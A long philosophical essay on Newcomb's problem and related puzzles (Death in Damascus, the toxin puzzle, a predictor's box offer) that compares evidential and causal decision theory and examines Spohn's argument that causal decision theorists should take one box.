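The test compares values within a row, and taking both boxes has the higher value in each row. EDT without the test compares the $990,000 in the first row with the $11,000 in the second. An agent who insists on a ratifiable act never makes that comparison, so a better predictor or a bigger prize would not change his choice. He takes both boxes because no other act passes the test, even though he can see that this leaves him with an expected $11,000.

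The table's $991,000 entry is the value of deciding on one box and then taking both. Some readers of Gardner's column planned to do this by changing their minds at the last minute, but a good predictor would foresee the change. This doesn't matter in the causal version, because the agent doesn't treat the act he is comparing as evidence. But Jeffrey wanted to keep EDT's formula, with probabilities conditional on both the decision and the act, so he needed the act to give no information about the prediction beyond what the decision gives. If the predictor forecasts people's final acts, including last-minute changes of mind, then deciding on one box and taking both is worth only about $11,000, and one-boxing passes the test.

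*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes Jeffrey, Eells and Huw Price as trying to patch EDT by letting the agent reconsider partway through, after he learns what he would otherwise have done. It judges these attempts "largely unsuccessful to date" and cites critics including Arif Ahmed and Andy Egan. According to Spohn, Jeffrey changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times.

### Letting act credences feed back

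Jeffrey's agent supposes that he has already decided. In Skyrms's theory, which Arntzenius and Joyce later adapted, the agent is still undecided and has an act credence for each option. As one option starts to look better, he grows more confident that he will choose it. His new confidence is evidence about the prediction, so he recalculates what his options are worth. He repeats this until his act credences stop changing.

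Let c be his credence that he will take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both sorts of people, the probability of the million is

0.99 × c + 0.01 × (1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.98 × c.

CDT then gives

U(one box) = 10,000 + 980,000 × c
U(two boxes) = 11,000 + 980,000 × c.

| Credence in one-boxing | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $892,000 | $893,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
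| 0.1 | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 0 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.9 that he will one-box. The average value of his options, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to choose each, is $892,100. Two-boxing is worth more than this and one-boxing is worth less, so he becomes more inclined to take both boxes. This lowers his credence in one-boxing and the value of both options, but two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more. He repeats this step until he is certain that he will take both boxes, which he now values at $11,000.

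His expected payoff fell by $882,000 as he deliberated, but his thinking could not have affected the money, because the predictor filled the box or left it empty before he began. He has only learned that he is a two-boxer, which is evidence that the box is empty. If he could have foreseen where his reasoning would lead, he should not have started with a credence of 0.9. Under a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a person's credence now should equal the credence he expects to have later. An agent who knows his own theory well should therefore expect $11,000 from the start.

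In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) accepts that the right act can indicate a bad outcome without causing it, as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem indicates that the opaque box is empty.

Self-reflection about regret also favours taking both boxes. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He describes a small version of Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, in which one box contains $1 and the other contains $10 or nothing. Mary, who follows EDT, values taking only the second box at $9 and taking both at $2. She types her choice into a computer and is shown what is in the boxes before she is paid. She doesn't completely trust her memory of what she typed, so she isn't certain of her choice even after seeing the contents.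 If she sees $10, she values the second box alone at $10 and both boxes at $11. If she sees nothing there, the values are $0 and $1. She will therefore wish she had typed "both" whatever she sees, and she knew this before she typed anything.

CDT's ranking does not reverse in this way. Looking into the boxes changes only how likely Mary thinks each amount is, and two-boxing is better by $1 whatever the amount. Arntzenius compares Mary's later self to a friend who shares her beliefs and goals, has more information, and is allowed to tell her only what to do. He thinks she should obviously take this friend's advice. A one-boxer can answer that Mary's regret is over $1, and that she expects to be looking at $10 when she feels it. But this returns to the argument from riches, which Arntzenius considers and dismisses.

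### Death in Damascus

Feedback makes no difference in Newcomb's problem because a change in the agent's credence raises or lowers the values of both options by the same amount. In a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, such a change raises one value and lowers the other. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or ride to Aleppo. Death will go to the city named in an appointment book, which was written weeks ago from very reliable predictions of where people would be. The man will die if and only if he is in that city.

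Suppose these predictions are right 99% of the time and the man cares only about surviving. Let c now be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that his appointment is in Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98 × c, the same formula as for the million. He survives if he goes to the city where he has no appointment.

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Damascus |
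|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.108 |

Under CDT, he should stay in Damascus when he is inclined to go to Aleppo, but go once he becomes inclined to stay. Neither act is ratifiable, because deciding on either city is strong evidence that he should be in the other. Philosophers call this decision instability. If he used CDT without feedback, he would act on whatever credence he happened to have, and might want to turn back as soon as he set out.

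With feedback, he settles at a credence of 0.5, where both cities look equally good. If the ride is unpleasant enough to cancel out a gain of 0.1 in his chance of surviving, the two acts instead look equally good when his credence in going is about 0.45. Under EDT, he should stay, because he has a 1% chance of surviving in either city and staying spares him the ride.

It is less clear what he should do once he reaches the balance point. Arntzenius thinks instability is a real problem for standard CDT, and he devised deliberational decision theory to escape it. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) says that deliberation in Arntzenius's and David Wallace's versions ends in a "mixed" decision, which gives each act a probability. Plommer argues that in many cases this relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and he tentatively defends Joyce's version instead.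 One could also let the man pick either city, since CDT ranks them equally at that point. None of this improves his prospects much if Death's book can also predict the pick, because once he has picked, he will again think he has a 1% chance of surviving.

Egan's counterexamples to CDT also involve acts that are evidence against themselves. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are the intentions he could form rather than the movements that follow from them. Here too, it matters whether a model separates the decision from the act. But the instability may come from something central to CDT. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that, given some minimal assumptions, instability follows from a principle that orthodox CDT satisfies. The principle applies when the agent's choice has no causal influence on whether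 some event happens, and two acts are equally rational if it doesn't happen. In that case, the first act is at least as rational as the second overall if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that the event happens.

### An offer that costs the buyer money

Lewis could say that two-boxers never had a chance at the million and do the best they can with the boxes they are given. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case where this excuse fails because the agent voluntarily loses money when he could keep what he has.

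A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer cannot randomize his choice in a way the seller can't predict.

If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. On average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar, so he loses $0.25. Under EDT, he should not buy.

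Under CDT, the buyer reasons differently. He cannot change what is in the boxes, so he asks how likely it is that each box contains money now, without treating his own purchase as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box and the second box, and let p₀ be his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money if she predicted either of the other two choices, and the same is true of the second. So

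P(money in the first box) = p₀ + p₂
P(money in the second box) = p₀ + p₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing the money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it.

Once the buyer has paid, he does treat his purchase as evidence, and he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth less than he paid. He could have predicted this before he bought it.

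Act credences do not stop him from buying. Suppose, for simplicity, that whenever the seller is wrong about someone who buys a box, she predicted that he would buy the other one. If the buyer is 90% sure that he will buy the first box, the probability that it contains money is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3, and he expects to lose $0.10 on it. The probability for the second box is 0.7, and he expects to gain $1.10. So he leans towards the second box, as the man in Damascus leans towards the other city. He settles at a credence of 0.5 for each, where each box has a 0.5 probability of containing money and an expected gain of $0.50. He would gain nothing by buying neither, so the feedback affects which box he buys but never stops him from buying one.

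Ratifiability does not help either, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he decides on one box, the other looks better. If he decides to buy neither, both boxes probably contain $3, so he should buy one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that if he refuses, he will use CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He would have lost nothing if he had refused to pay on Monday and bought no box on Tuesday.

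### What causal theorists can reply

The simplest reply is that the seller cannot predict a buyer who is a good causal deliberator. At the balance point, the buyer has no reason to prefer either box, and if the seller can't foresee his pick, she will be right only half the time. He then gains $0.50 on average, as he expected. So the buyer benefits from being hard to predict when he chooses, unlike a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem.

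However, the seller needs only a slight advantage. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, a CDT buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, and the seller still makes about $0.055 per sale. People are often predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against humans. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Denying that such a program really follows CDT would make the theory useless for any agent that others can predict.

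Giving the buyer a coin helps him in some versions of the offer, but not in all of them. CDT never ranks tossing the coin above both boxes, so an agent can follow the theory and break ties alphabetically. The seller can also punish randomising by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if she sees him toss the coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so under CDT he buys a box without tossing it, and she profits as before. The coin can still help him if she instead leaves the boxes empty whenever she merely predicts a toss, because he may then think they are probably empty and keep his dollar.

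Neal gives the most recent defence of this general kind, although he applies it to a different case. He argues that Newcomb's problem could really happen with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns, and that taking both boxes would then be correct. By contrast, he argues that "Newcomb insurance", a variant in which the agent makes a sequence of decisions, would take fantastic technology, such as a simulation of the agent's thoughts. CDT might be unstable in that setting, but he thinks that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. This doesn't answer the offer of the two boxes, which needs only a predictor who is right slightly more than half the time. The reply is most plausible for a buyer who can keep his final pick unpredictable, and least plausible for a program whose code the seller has read.

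Ahmed has also devised a bet that involves no predictor, so being unpredictable doesn't help the agent. Kment discusses a version in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything he does. He can raise his arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, made it necessary that he would keep it down.

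| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If he raises his arm, P must be false, and he loses $1. If he keeps it down, P must be true, and he gains $1. But P is about the past, so under the usual form of CDT he assigns it the same probability q whatever he does. Raising his arm is then worth 11 × q − 1, and keeping it down is worth 11 × q − 10. Raising it is worth $9 more for every q, so under CDT he should raise it, and no amount of feedback can change that. Raising his arm is also ratifiable, because if he supposes that he has decided to do it, q is 0, and he prefers losing $1 to losing $10. Kment concludes that he should keep his arm down. On Kment's account, an agent should use EDT when he assumes that facts beyond his influence determine his act, use CDT when he assumes that they don't, and average the two results according to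 how likely he thinks each assumption is.

Some causal theorists might accept the losses and deny that they show anything irrational. In the single offer, the loss is only expected, and the two sides disagree about which expectation matters. This defence is harder to make when the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday, because everyone agrees that he has lost that money. He could reply that people often have good reasons to see a choice differently at different times, as when CDT favours a one-boxing policy only until the predictor has examined the agent. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over it on Monday than on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute his change of view to CDT's treating a present choice differently from past and future ones. Spohn's ban on act credences likewise covers only present acts.

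A causal theorist could instead change the theory so that on Tuesday he follows the policy he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but he would still lose money in the single offer, where there is no earlier decision. He would also have to say which earlier time counts. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have chosen at his first decision, he should take one box, but only because he had to decide about the peppermint before the predictor examined him.

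Imprecise probabilities are more promising. Perhaps the buyer should consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which the first box is probably empty and a set on which the second is. He then judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Buying either box looks like a loss, so he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every set of probabilities. However, he no longer maximises a single expected utility. He might refuse both of two bets even though at least one is favourable on each set of probabilities.

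Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox two-boxing CDT, but they allow this kind of modification as well as the more drastic step of giving up dominance reasoning. They count Spohn's later theory among those on which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and buys neither of the seller's boxes.

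## Spohn's argument: the decision as a common cause of prediction and act

In Eells's graph, something hidden causes both the prediction and the agent's decision, and an agent who knows his own decision takes both boxes. Spohn's only change to that graph is to make the decision itself cause the prediction. He leads up to this change with a puzzle about intentions whose setup already includes the corresponding arrow.

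### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours but has no after-effects. The scientist checks with a "cerebroscope", a device that detects intentions in the brain. The reward depends only on the device's reading, so if it is positive, he can keep the money whether or not he drinks.

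The man thinks $10,000 is well worth a few hours of sickness. But he knows that by noon the reading will be in the past, and drinking will bring him nothing except sickness. He will then have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how he can honestly intend to. The cerebroscope would detect that he was only pretending.

If we leave out his state of mind, the causal graph has two separate arrows:

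- drinking → sickness
- reading → reward

Suppose he would pay $500 to avoid the sickness. Not drinking is then better by $500 whatever the reading was, just as taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor did.

This graph omits the intention, which is what the scientist is paying for. Spohn adds it as a decision node, and there are two places where it could go. The man might make up his mind only at noon, in front of the glass:

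- decision → drinking
- drinking → sickness
- reading → reward

This decision comes too late to influence the reading, so he should decide not to drink. But the scientist asked him to decide before midnight, and an early decision has two effects:

- decision → reading
- decision → drinking
- reading → reward
- drinking → sickness

The decision is now a common cause of the reading and the drinking. If the cerebroscope is reliable, deciding to drink brings him $10,000 and makes him sick, which he would pay $500 to avoid, so his net gain is $9,500. Deciding not to drink brings him nothing. He should therefore decide to drink, and at noon he should drink without further thought.

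Deciding, in the strong sense used here, means intending to stick to a decision and refusing to reconsider it. Spohn first published the argument in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), where he says that even hoping to escape the toxin, for example by being physically unable to drink it, would ruin the intention. But someone who intends to drink the toxin and then finds at noon that he can't swallow it still had the intention and has earned the money.

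The early graph seems to represent what the scientist wants correctly. Someone could still doubt that a man who foresees his situation at noon can make such a decision, but if he can, he is better off making it.

### The same change in Newcomb's problem

By 2003, Spohn had come to think that a rational agent should adapt to the conditions of success. He was also troubled by the case of a two-boxer who faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the last day the two-boxer will take both boxes, and a predictor with a correct theory about him will foresee it. Since this is already settled, he has no reason to take only one box the day before, so he will take both then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. He ends up with $100,000, when a hundred full boxes would have brought him $100 million.

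Spohn's graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape as the early graph for the toxin:

- decision → prediction
- decision → act
- prediction → payoff
- act → payoff

Spohn treats the agent's decision as the common cause of the prediction and the act, the role Eells gives to a hidden variable. He calls this suggestion "shamefully simple". If the decision strongly influences the prediction, the agent should decide to take only one box and then do so.

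To show why the agent should believe that his decision has this influence, Spohn has him ask how the predictor is right so often. Luck is too improbable after so many successes, and if she went by the shape of people's noses, she would still be right only by luck. The agent's theory about himself is that he is rational and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. He can't believe that anyone has a better theory about him, so he should assume that her method is connected with the way he decides.

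That leaves two explanations of why the predictor is right. Either the agent's decision influences her prediction or something else influences both. Spohn prefers the first explanation because she is much more likely to have observed the effects of the agent's rationality than its causes.

This makes the graph plausible but doesn't establish it. In 2003 Spohn claimed only that the agent *may* see his situation this way. He couldn't say the agent should, because it is too unclear how the predictor works. The title of the 2012 article says that causal decision theorists "should" one-box, but the argument still depends on the predictor responding to the decision and on the decision being made early. Spohn suggests that a person who first hears of the boxes when they are in front of him may have been committed to taking one box all along, and he concedes that this may be the weak part of his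 account.

### A desire that causes cancer

Spohn supports the argument with a variant of the smoking gene example. Smoking is again harmless, but this time the desire to smoke causes lung cancer by some other route, so the desire is a common cause of smoking and cancer.

Suppose smoking and cancer have the same values as in the gene case, and the desire raises the probability of cancer from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who has the desire and smokes can expect 1,000 − 900,000 = −899,000, and someone who lacks the desire and abstains can expect −100,000. Causal theorists rejected these figures when EDT produced them in the gene case, but they can accept them here because the desire causes the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. Spohn concludes that a rational person who knew these facts would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

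Spohn still recommends smoking in the original case, because the gene causes both the desire and the cancer, and a person who got rid of the desire would still have the gene. His recommendation depends on whether the harm comes from the state of mind itself or from something that causes it.

The comparison with Newcomb's problem is weaker in one respect, because people usually can't drop a craving the way they can choose an option. A man who can't drop the desire is 90% likely to get cancer whether or not he smokes, so he may as well smoke. Spohn's advice is for someone whose desires respond to his reasons. For the advice to apply in Newcomb's problem, the agent must likewise be able to shape his decision by thinking about its effects.

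### Leaving a variable out of a causal graph

An agent choosing between acts normally uses a model with no decision node. Spohn therefore has to explain how graphs with decision nodes relate to graphs without them, and most of his article is about this.

Spohn's causal graphs consist of a finite set of variables and arrows from direct causes to their effects. Each variable concerns a particular thing at a particular time, such as one person's income in 2007. Arrows run from earlier variables to later ones and never form a loop.

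The causal Markov condition connects the arrows to probabilities. Once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further information about it from within the graph. A second condition, minimality, excludes superfluous arrows by requiring the direct causes to be the smallest set of variables for which this is true. Other theorists treat these conditions as assumptions that usually hold, but Spohn uses them to define direct causal dependence, so what counts as a direct cause can vary with the variables in the graph.

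Suppose, for example, that falling air pressure first lowers a barometer's reading and then brings a storm. The full graph has arrows from the pressure to both the barometer and the storm. If we leave out the pressure, the barometer still gives us information about the storm, but nothing left in the graph explains why. The smaller graph therefore needs an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Removing a common cause always leaves an arrow like this between its effects, normally from the earlier effect to the later one.

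If A causes C and C causes B, removing C from the causal graph also leaves an arrow from A to B, so A appears to cause B directly.

A rarer case involves a lamp that needs both a switch and mains power, and a fridge that needs only the power. If the lamp is dark although the switch is on, the power is probably off and the fridge will soon get warm. Leaving the power out of the graph therefore produces arrows to the fridge from both the lamp and the switch.

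Spohn shows that, apart from exceptional cases, a graph reduced by these rules fits the probabilities of the remaining variables exactly. An arrow in a small graph may therefore represent one variable's influence on another, or it may result from leaving out a common cause. Since nobody works with a graph of everything, any arrow might be there because a common cause was left out.

The other operation is truncation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl also describes. It deletes the arrows into the action node, and its effect on the probabilities is easiest to see in a formula. In a causal graph, the probability of a whole course of events is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given its direct causes. For a decision d, an act a and a forecast f, Spohn's Newcomb graph gives

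P(d, a, f) = P(d) × P(a | d) × P(f | d).

Truncation removes the factor for the act, P(a | d). The agent is left with

P(d) × P(f | d),

in which the act does not appear. The forecast is now independent of the act.

Suppose the predictor reads decisions with 0.99 accuracy, and let q be the agent's probability that he has decided on one box. The probability of the million is then 0.01 + 0.98 × q, whether he takes one box or both. As in Skyrms's model, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every value of q. So an agent can draw an arrow from his decision to the prediction and still choose both boxes, if he keeps the decision node and truncates at the act. Spohn's result depends on also removing the decision node in a particular way.

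### Putting decisions into the model

Spohn introduces decision nodes partly to solve Newcomb's problem, but he thinks any theory of planning needs them. His example is a man who has lost his glasses. The quickest plan would be to look in the office if he left them there, and in the fridge if he left them there. He can't carry out this plan, because he doesn't know where they are. People can make their acts depend only on what they know, and so on their own states of mind. A model of the plans someone can follow therefore has to include those states.

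A reflexive decision graph has nodes for acts, nodes for decisions and nodes for everything else that happens. Each act has exactly one direct cause, which is a decision, and each decision causes at least one act.

Spohn's graph allows only one decision for each act because it represents the agent's own point of view, and an agent who expects to decide again about the same act has not yet decided. Spohn considers an apparent exception, a woman who honestly promises to marry a man and two weeks later no longer wants to. An observer can say that she decided twice, but while she is making the first decision she can't also expect to make a second one about whether to marry him. For the same reason, an agent can't use such a graph to plan to settle on one box and then switch.

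The definition is otherwise permissive. One decision may settle a series of acts. A decision may also come long before the act, as when someone chooses in January where to spend the summer. And a decision may have effects that don't come about through the act. Spohn says his entire argument "stands and falls" with this last possibility.

His evidence for it is ordinary social life. We learn what other people intend from their faces, gestures and emotions as well as from what they do. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, a later research proposal, Spohn grants that nature responds to our states of mind almost only through our acts, but points out that other people respond to them directly. This is hard to deny, and the argument for one-boxing needs only a predictor who reads decisions slightly better than chance, since the break-even accuracy is again 0.5005.

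A reflexive model adds probabilities and utilities to the graph and must satisfy some further conditions. The first is self-knowledge, which Spohn takes from Eells. At the time of his first decision, the agent gives a probability of 1 to the decision state he is actually in. He may not have expected to be in that state, and he may later forget that he was in it.

The reflexive model describes the agent's state of mind, but that state is also a value of one of the model's variables, so the model seems to contain itself. Spohn answers that the state inside is a smaller, ordinary decision model containing everything the agent needs to make his choice. The reflexive model adds only his belief that he is in this state and what follows from that belief, including the prediction that he will take one box.

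This also lets Spohn keep the no-probabilities-for-acts principle in a milder form. The reflexive model assigns a probability to every variable, including the present act, so it is consistent with the view that people can predict themselves. But the agent chooses using the smaller model, which assigns no probability to that act.

### Removing the decision and keeping its trace

The second condition says how the two models must fit together. The smaller one has to be the "truncated reduction" of the reflexive one, which the agent obtains in four steps:

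1. Keep every arrow that neither starts nor ends at the first decision node.
2. Draw an arrow from each direct cause of the decision to each of its effects.
3. Draw an arrow from each act that the decision causes to each of its other effects.
4. Delete the decision node and every arrow that ends at one of those acts.

In Spohn's Newcomb graph the decision has no causes, so the second step adds nothing. The third step adds an arrow from the act to the prediction. After the fourth step, the graph is:

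- act → prediction
- act → payoff
- prediction → payoff

The prediction comes before the act, so the first of these arrows runs backwards in time. Everyone agrees that a person should take one box if his act can cause an earlier prediction, but Spohn considers backward causation absurd and doesn't need it here. He calls the arrow a "shadow arrow", which is what remains after a common cause is removed from the graph, like the arrow from the barometer to the storm. Here the removed cause is the decision, on which both the act and the prediction depend.

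An arrow from the act to the prediction needs justification, because the ordinary rule for removing a common cause leaves an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one, which here means from the prediction to the act. Truncation would then delete that arrow because it ends at an act. This would leave the agent with the usual graph, in which the prediction and the act are not linked and taking both boxes is better.

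Suppose instead that the predictor scans the agent's brain when he decides, but doesn't work out her prediction or fill the box until after he has chosen, and never looks at what he chose. The prediction is then later than the act, so the ordinary rule produces an arrow from the act to the prediction, and truncation doesn't remove it. Taking one box would then be the better choice. Spohn thinks the timing can't matter this much, because the decision causes both the act and the prediction in either version. To treat the two versions alike and still keep the information about the common cause of the act and the prediction, he draws the arrow from the act to the prediction in both.

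Spohn calls this the "final crucial step" of his explanation, but the demand for equal treatment doesn't quite justify it. Dropping the arrow in both versions would also treat them alike. A two-boxer would probably want this, since the act doesn't cause the late prediction either.

Spohn's 2003 article contains a better reason. An agent can maximise the expected utility of his act or of his decision. Usually both aims favour the same choice, but they can favour different ones when a decision has important effects that don't pass through the act. Spohn holds that the agent should then maximise the expected utility of his decision. Only a reflexive model makes this comparison explicit. The backward arrow preserves the result of the comparison in a model that contains only acts. On this reading, the graphs show that one-boxing is possible without any strange causes, while the case for one-boxing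 rests on the claim that we should evaluate decisions rather than acts.

### What the two models say about the money

If the predictor reads decisions with an accuracy of 0.99 and the agent always does what he has decided, then deciding on one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box with a probability of 0.99, which makes that decision worth $990,000. Deciding on both boxes lowers the probability to 0.01, which makes that decision worth $11,000.

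| Model | One box | Both boxes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated at the act, with the decision left in | $10,000 + $980,000 × q | $11,000 + $980,000 × q | Both, by $1,000 |
| Reflexive model, comparing decisions | $990,000 | $11,000 | One, by $979,000 |
| Truncated reduction, comparing acts | $990,000 | $11,000 | One, by $979,000 |

The $991,000 that made one-boxing fail Jeffrey's test does not appear in the second or third row.

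The third row raises a technical difficulty. By the self-knowledge condition, an agent who has decided on one box is certain that he has. If he always does what he decides, he is also certain that he will not take both boxes. The probability of the million given that he takes both is then undefined, because the usual formula would divide by zero. Spohn proposes in a footnote to approach certainty through ever smaller positive probabilities. Suppose the agent leaves a one in a million chance that he has decided on both boxes. If he took both, he would have to conclude that he had decided to, and the probability of the million would be 0.01. That probability would be the same if the chance were one in a billion.

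The result would be different for an agent who remained certain about his own state but thought his hand might slip. Taking both boxes would tell him only that it had slipped. He would still think the million 99% likely, so taking both would be worth $991,000 to him, and he would reach Eells's conclusion from Spohn's graph. Spohn avoids this by removing the agent's certainty about his own state, and everything that follows from it, before calculating the probabilities for the smaller model. This step makes sense if the agent is comparing decisions, because he then has to consider what would have happened if he had made the other one. It would be hard to defend if he were only asking what to do with his hand.

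The agent doesn't have to be sure that Spohn's graph is the right one. Let w be his probability that the predictor responds to his decision, and suppose that otherwise Eells's graph is correct. Deciding on one box gains him $979,000 in the first case and costs him $1,000 in the second. It is the better decision when

979,000 × w > 1,000 × (1 − w),

which means when w is more than about 0.00102. One chance in a thousand is very nearly enough, provided that he can still make the decision early enough to influence her. This answers much of the worry that nobody knows how the predictor works.

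The result also changes the hundred-day version of the problem. If taking one box is rational on the last day, reasoning backwards from that day no longer leads to two-boxing on the earlier days. An agent who takes one box every day can expect $99 million from a 99% reliable predictor. Spohn adds that the agent has more reason to resist the extra thousand dollars here than in a single round, because taking it once could undermine the predictor's belief that the agent is rational.

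### Why Spohn considers this causal decision theory

Spohn denies that he has switched to EDT, although the truncated reduction gives the same figures. All the arrows in the reflexive model are ordinary causal arrows, and he gives weight to a correlation between an act and an earlier event only if the decision is their common cause. His advice therefore differs from EDT's when the common cause precedes the decision.

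| Case | EDT, applied directly | CDT, applied to the act | Spohn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gene causes the desire to smoke and cancer | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| The desire to smoke causes cancer | Abstain | Smoke | Abstain |
| Toxin puzzle | Drink | Don't drink | Drink |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both boxes | Take one box |

Spohn also argues that two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, since Eells's version of EDT recommends it too. He thinks the border between the two theories is unclear anyway, since it differs from version to version. For him, the core of CDT is that whatever doesn't depend causally on an act is also probabilistically independent of it in the model the agent uses to choose. The truncated reduction satisfies this, as long as we count the backward arrow as a form of causal dependence relative to the variables in the graph.

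A two-boxer can reject that last point. He can say that the act has no influence on the prediction in any sense that matters, and that CDT values acts by their influence. By that standard, Spohn has extended CDT from acts to decisions. But the extension relies only on causal relations, so someone who accepts that decisions are causes and that their effects matter can adopt it without treating acts as good or bad news.

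### Models with several decisions

Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle each involve only one decision and one act. For such cases Spohn uses the familiar rule of choosing the act with the highest conditional expected utility in the truncated reduction. If the agent will make further decisions later, perhaps with different beliefs and desires, the model needs a rule that connects these decisions, and Spohn says of that rule, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows".

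One candidate is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what he will find best at the last decision, then works backwards and makes the best choice now given those predictions. Another is resolute choice, defended by the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which the agent picks the best overall plan and carries it out. In the toxin puzzle, the sophisticated agent predicts that he will refuse to drink at noon, so he never forms the intention, while the resolute agent gets the $10,000. Spohn's models contain elements of both approaches, because a single decision can cover one act or many. But he doubts that sophisticated choice is right in general, because a person's present and future points of view may be related in more complicated ways.

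Spohn continued to work on the problem in *Reflexive Rationality*, a project that ran from 2011 to 2016 and aimed to cover arbitrary changes of belief and desire, not just those that come from new information. In a later proposal, which the German Research Foundation approved in July 2019 according to his curriculum vitae, he also extends the theory to cooperation between several agents and still calls the decision rule the "central problem". His solution, as in his talk on free will, is to let a person evaluate his possible future states of mind. Learning usually leads to a better state, forgetting and brainwashing lead to worse ones, and ageing can do either. The evaluation is the person's own, and Spohn claims no objective standard for it.

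Another gap affects even the cases with a single decision. Spohn says the agent can choose when to decide and should pick the time with the higher expected utility. For the toxin this means before midnight, and for the boxes it means before the prediction. But a reflexive model has a fixed graph, in which the decision's place is already set, so it can't represent a choice between deciding early and deciding late. Spohn acknowledges this and thinks the theory could be extended to cover it. As it stands, the model can rank an early decision for one box above an early decision for both, but only after the agent has settled on the early graph.

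## Objections to Spohn's argument and the replies

In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes only when he is standing in front of them. By then the predictor has already made her prediction, so no decision he makes there can have influenced it. Spohn's early graph therefore seems to describe a different situation, in which somebody told the agent about the boxes in advance.

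### Deciding after the prediction

Spohn replies that someone who starts deliberating late may have decided earlier. People hold many opinions before they ever think about them, such as that no polar bears live in the wild in Africa. Spohn thinks decisions can be like this too, and that people who deliberate often find they were already committed. The agent in Newcomb's problem may likewise discover that, by being rational, he has been committed to taking one box all along. On this account, the predictor filled the box because she had observed how consistently rational he was.

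Suppose, however, that a man had never heard of Newcomb's problem and had no view about anything like it when the predictor examined him last week. At the boxes he works through the dominance argument, then thinks of something like Spohn's argument, wavers for an hour and settles on one box. It may have been certain last week that he would end up there, just as it was certain that he would answer 408 if asked to multiply 17 by 24. But he didn't believe that 17 × 24 = 408 until he had worked it out. By contrast, his opinion about polar bears follows at once from other things he believes. Newcomb's problem seems more like the multiplication because it takes work, although it leads careful people to different answers and the multiplication doesn't.

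Spohn's own history makes his argument harder to defend. He was a convinced two-boxer for about 25 years, and a good predictor who examined him in 1990 would have left the opaque box empty. Either he wasn't rational in 1990, or being rational isn't enough to commit someone to taking one box.

The predictor must have detected something in the man last week, perhaps his patience or his taste for a certain kind of argument. This trait led to both her prediction and his decision an hour ago. But then it is the hidden common cause in Eells's graph, where deciding to take one box costs the agent $1,000 and does nothing to fill the box. Spohn could count the trait as part of the decision, but the man didn't acquire it by thinking about the boxes, so he can't have acquired it to get the million.

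Saying that the man is uncovering an old commitment doesn't help, because he can no longer choose which commitment to uncover. He may hope it is a commitment to one box, since that would be good news about the money, but causal theorists don't accept good news as a reason to act. He also can't rely on the calculation that even a 0.00102 probability of influencing the predictor is enough. That probability has to concern the decision he is making now, and an old commitment that his present thinking can't alter doesn't increase it.

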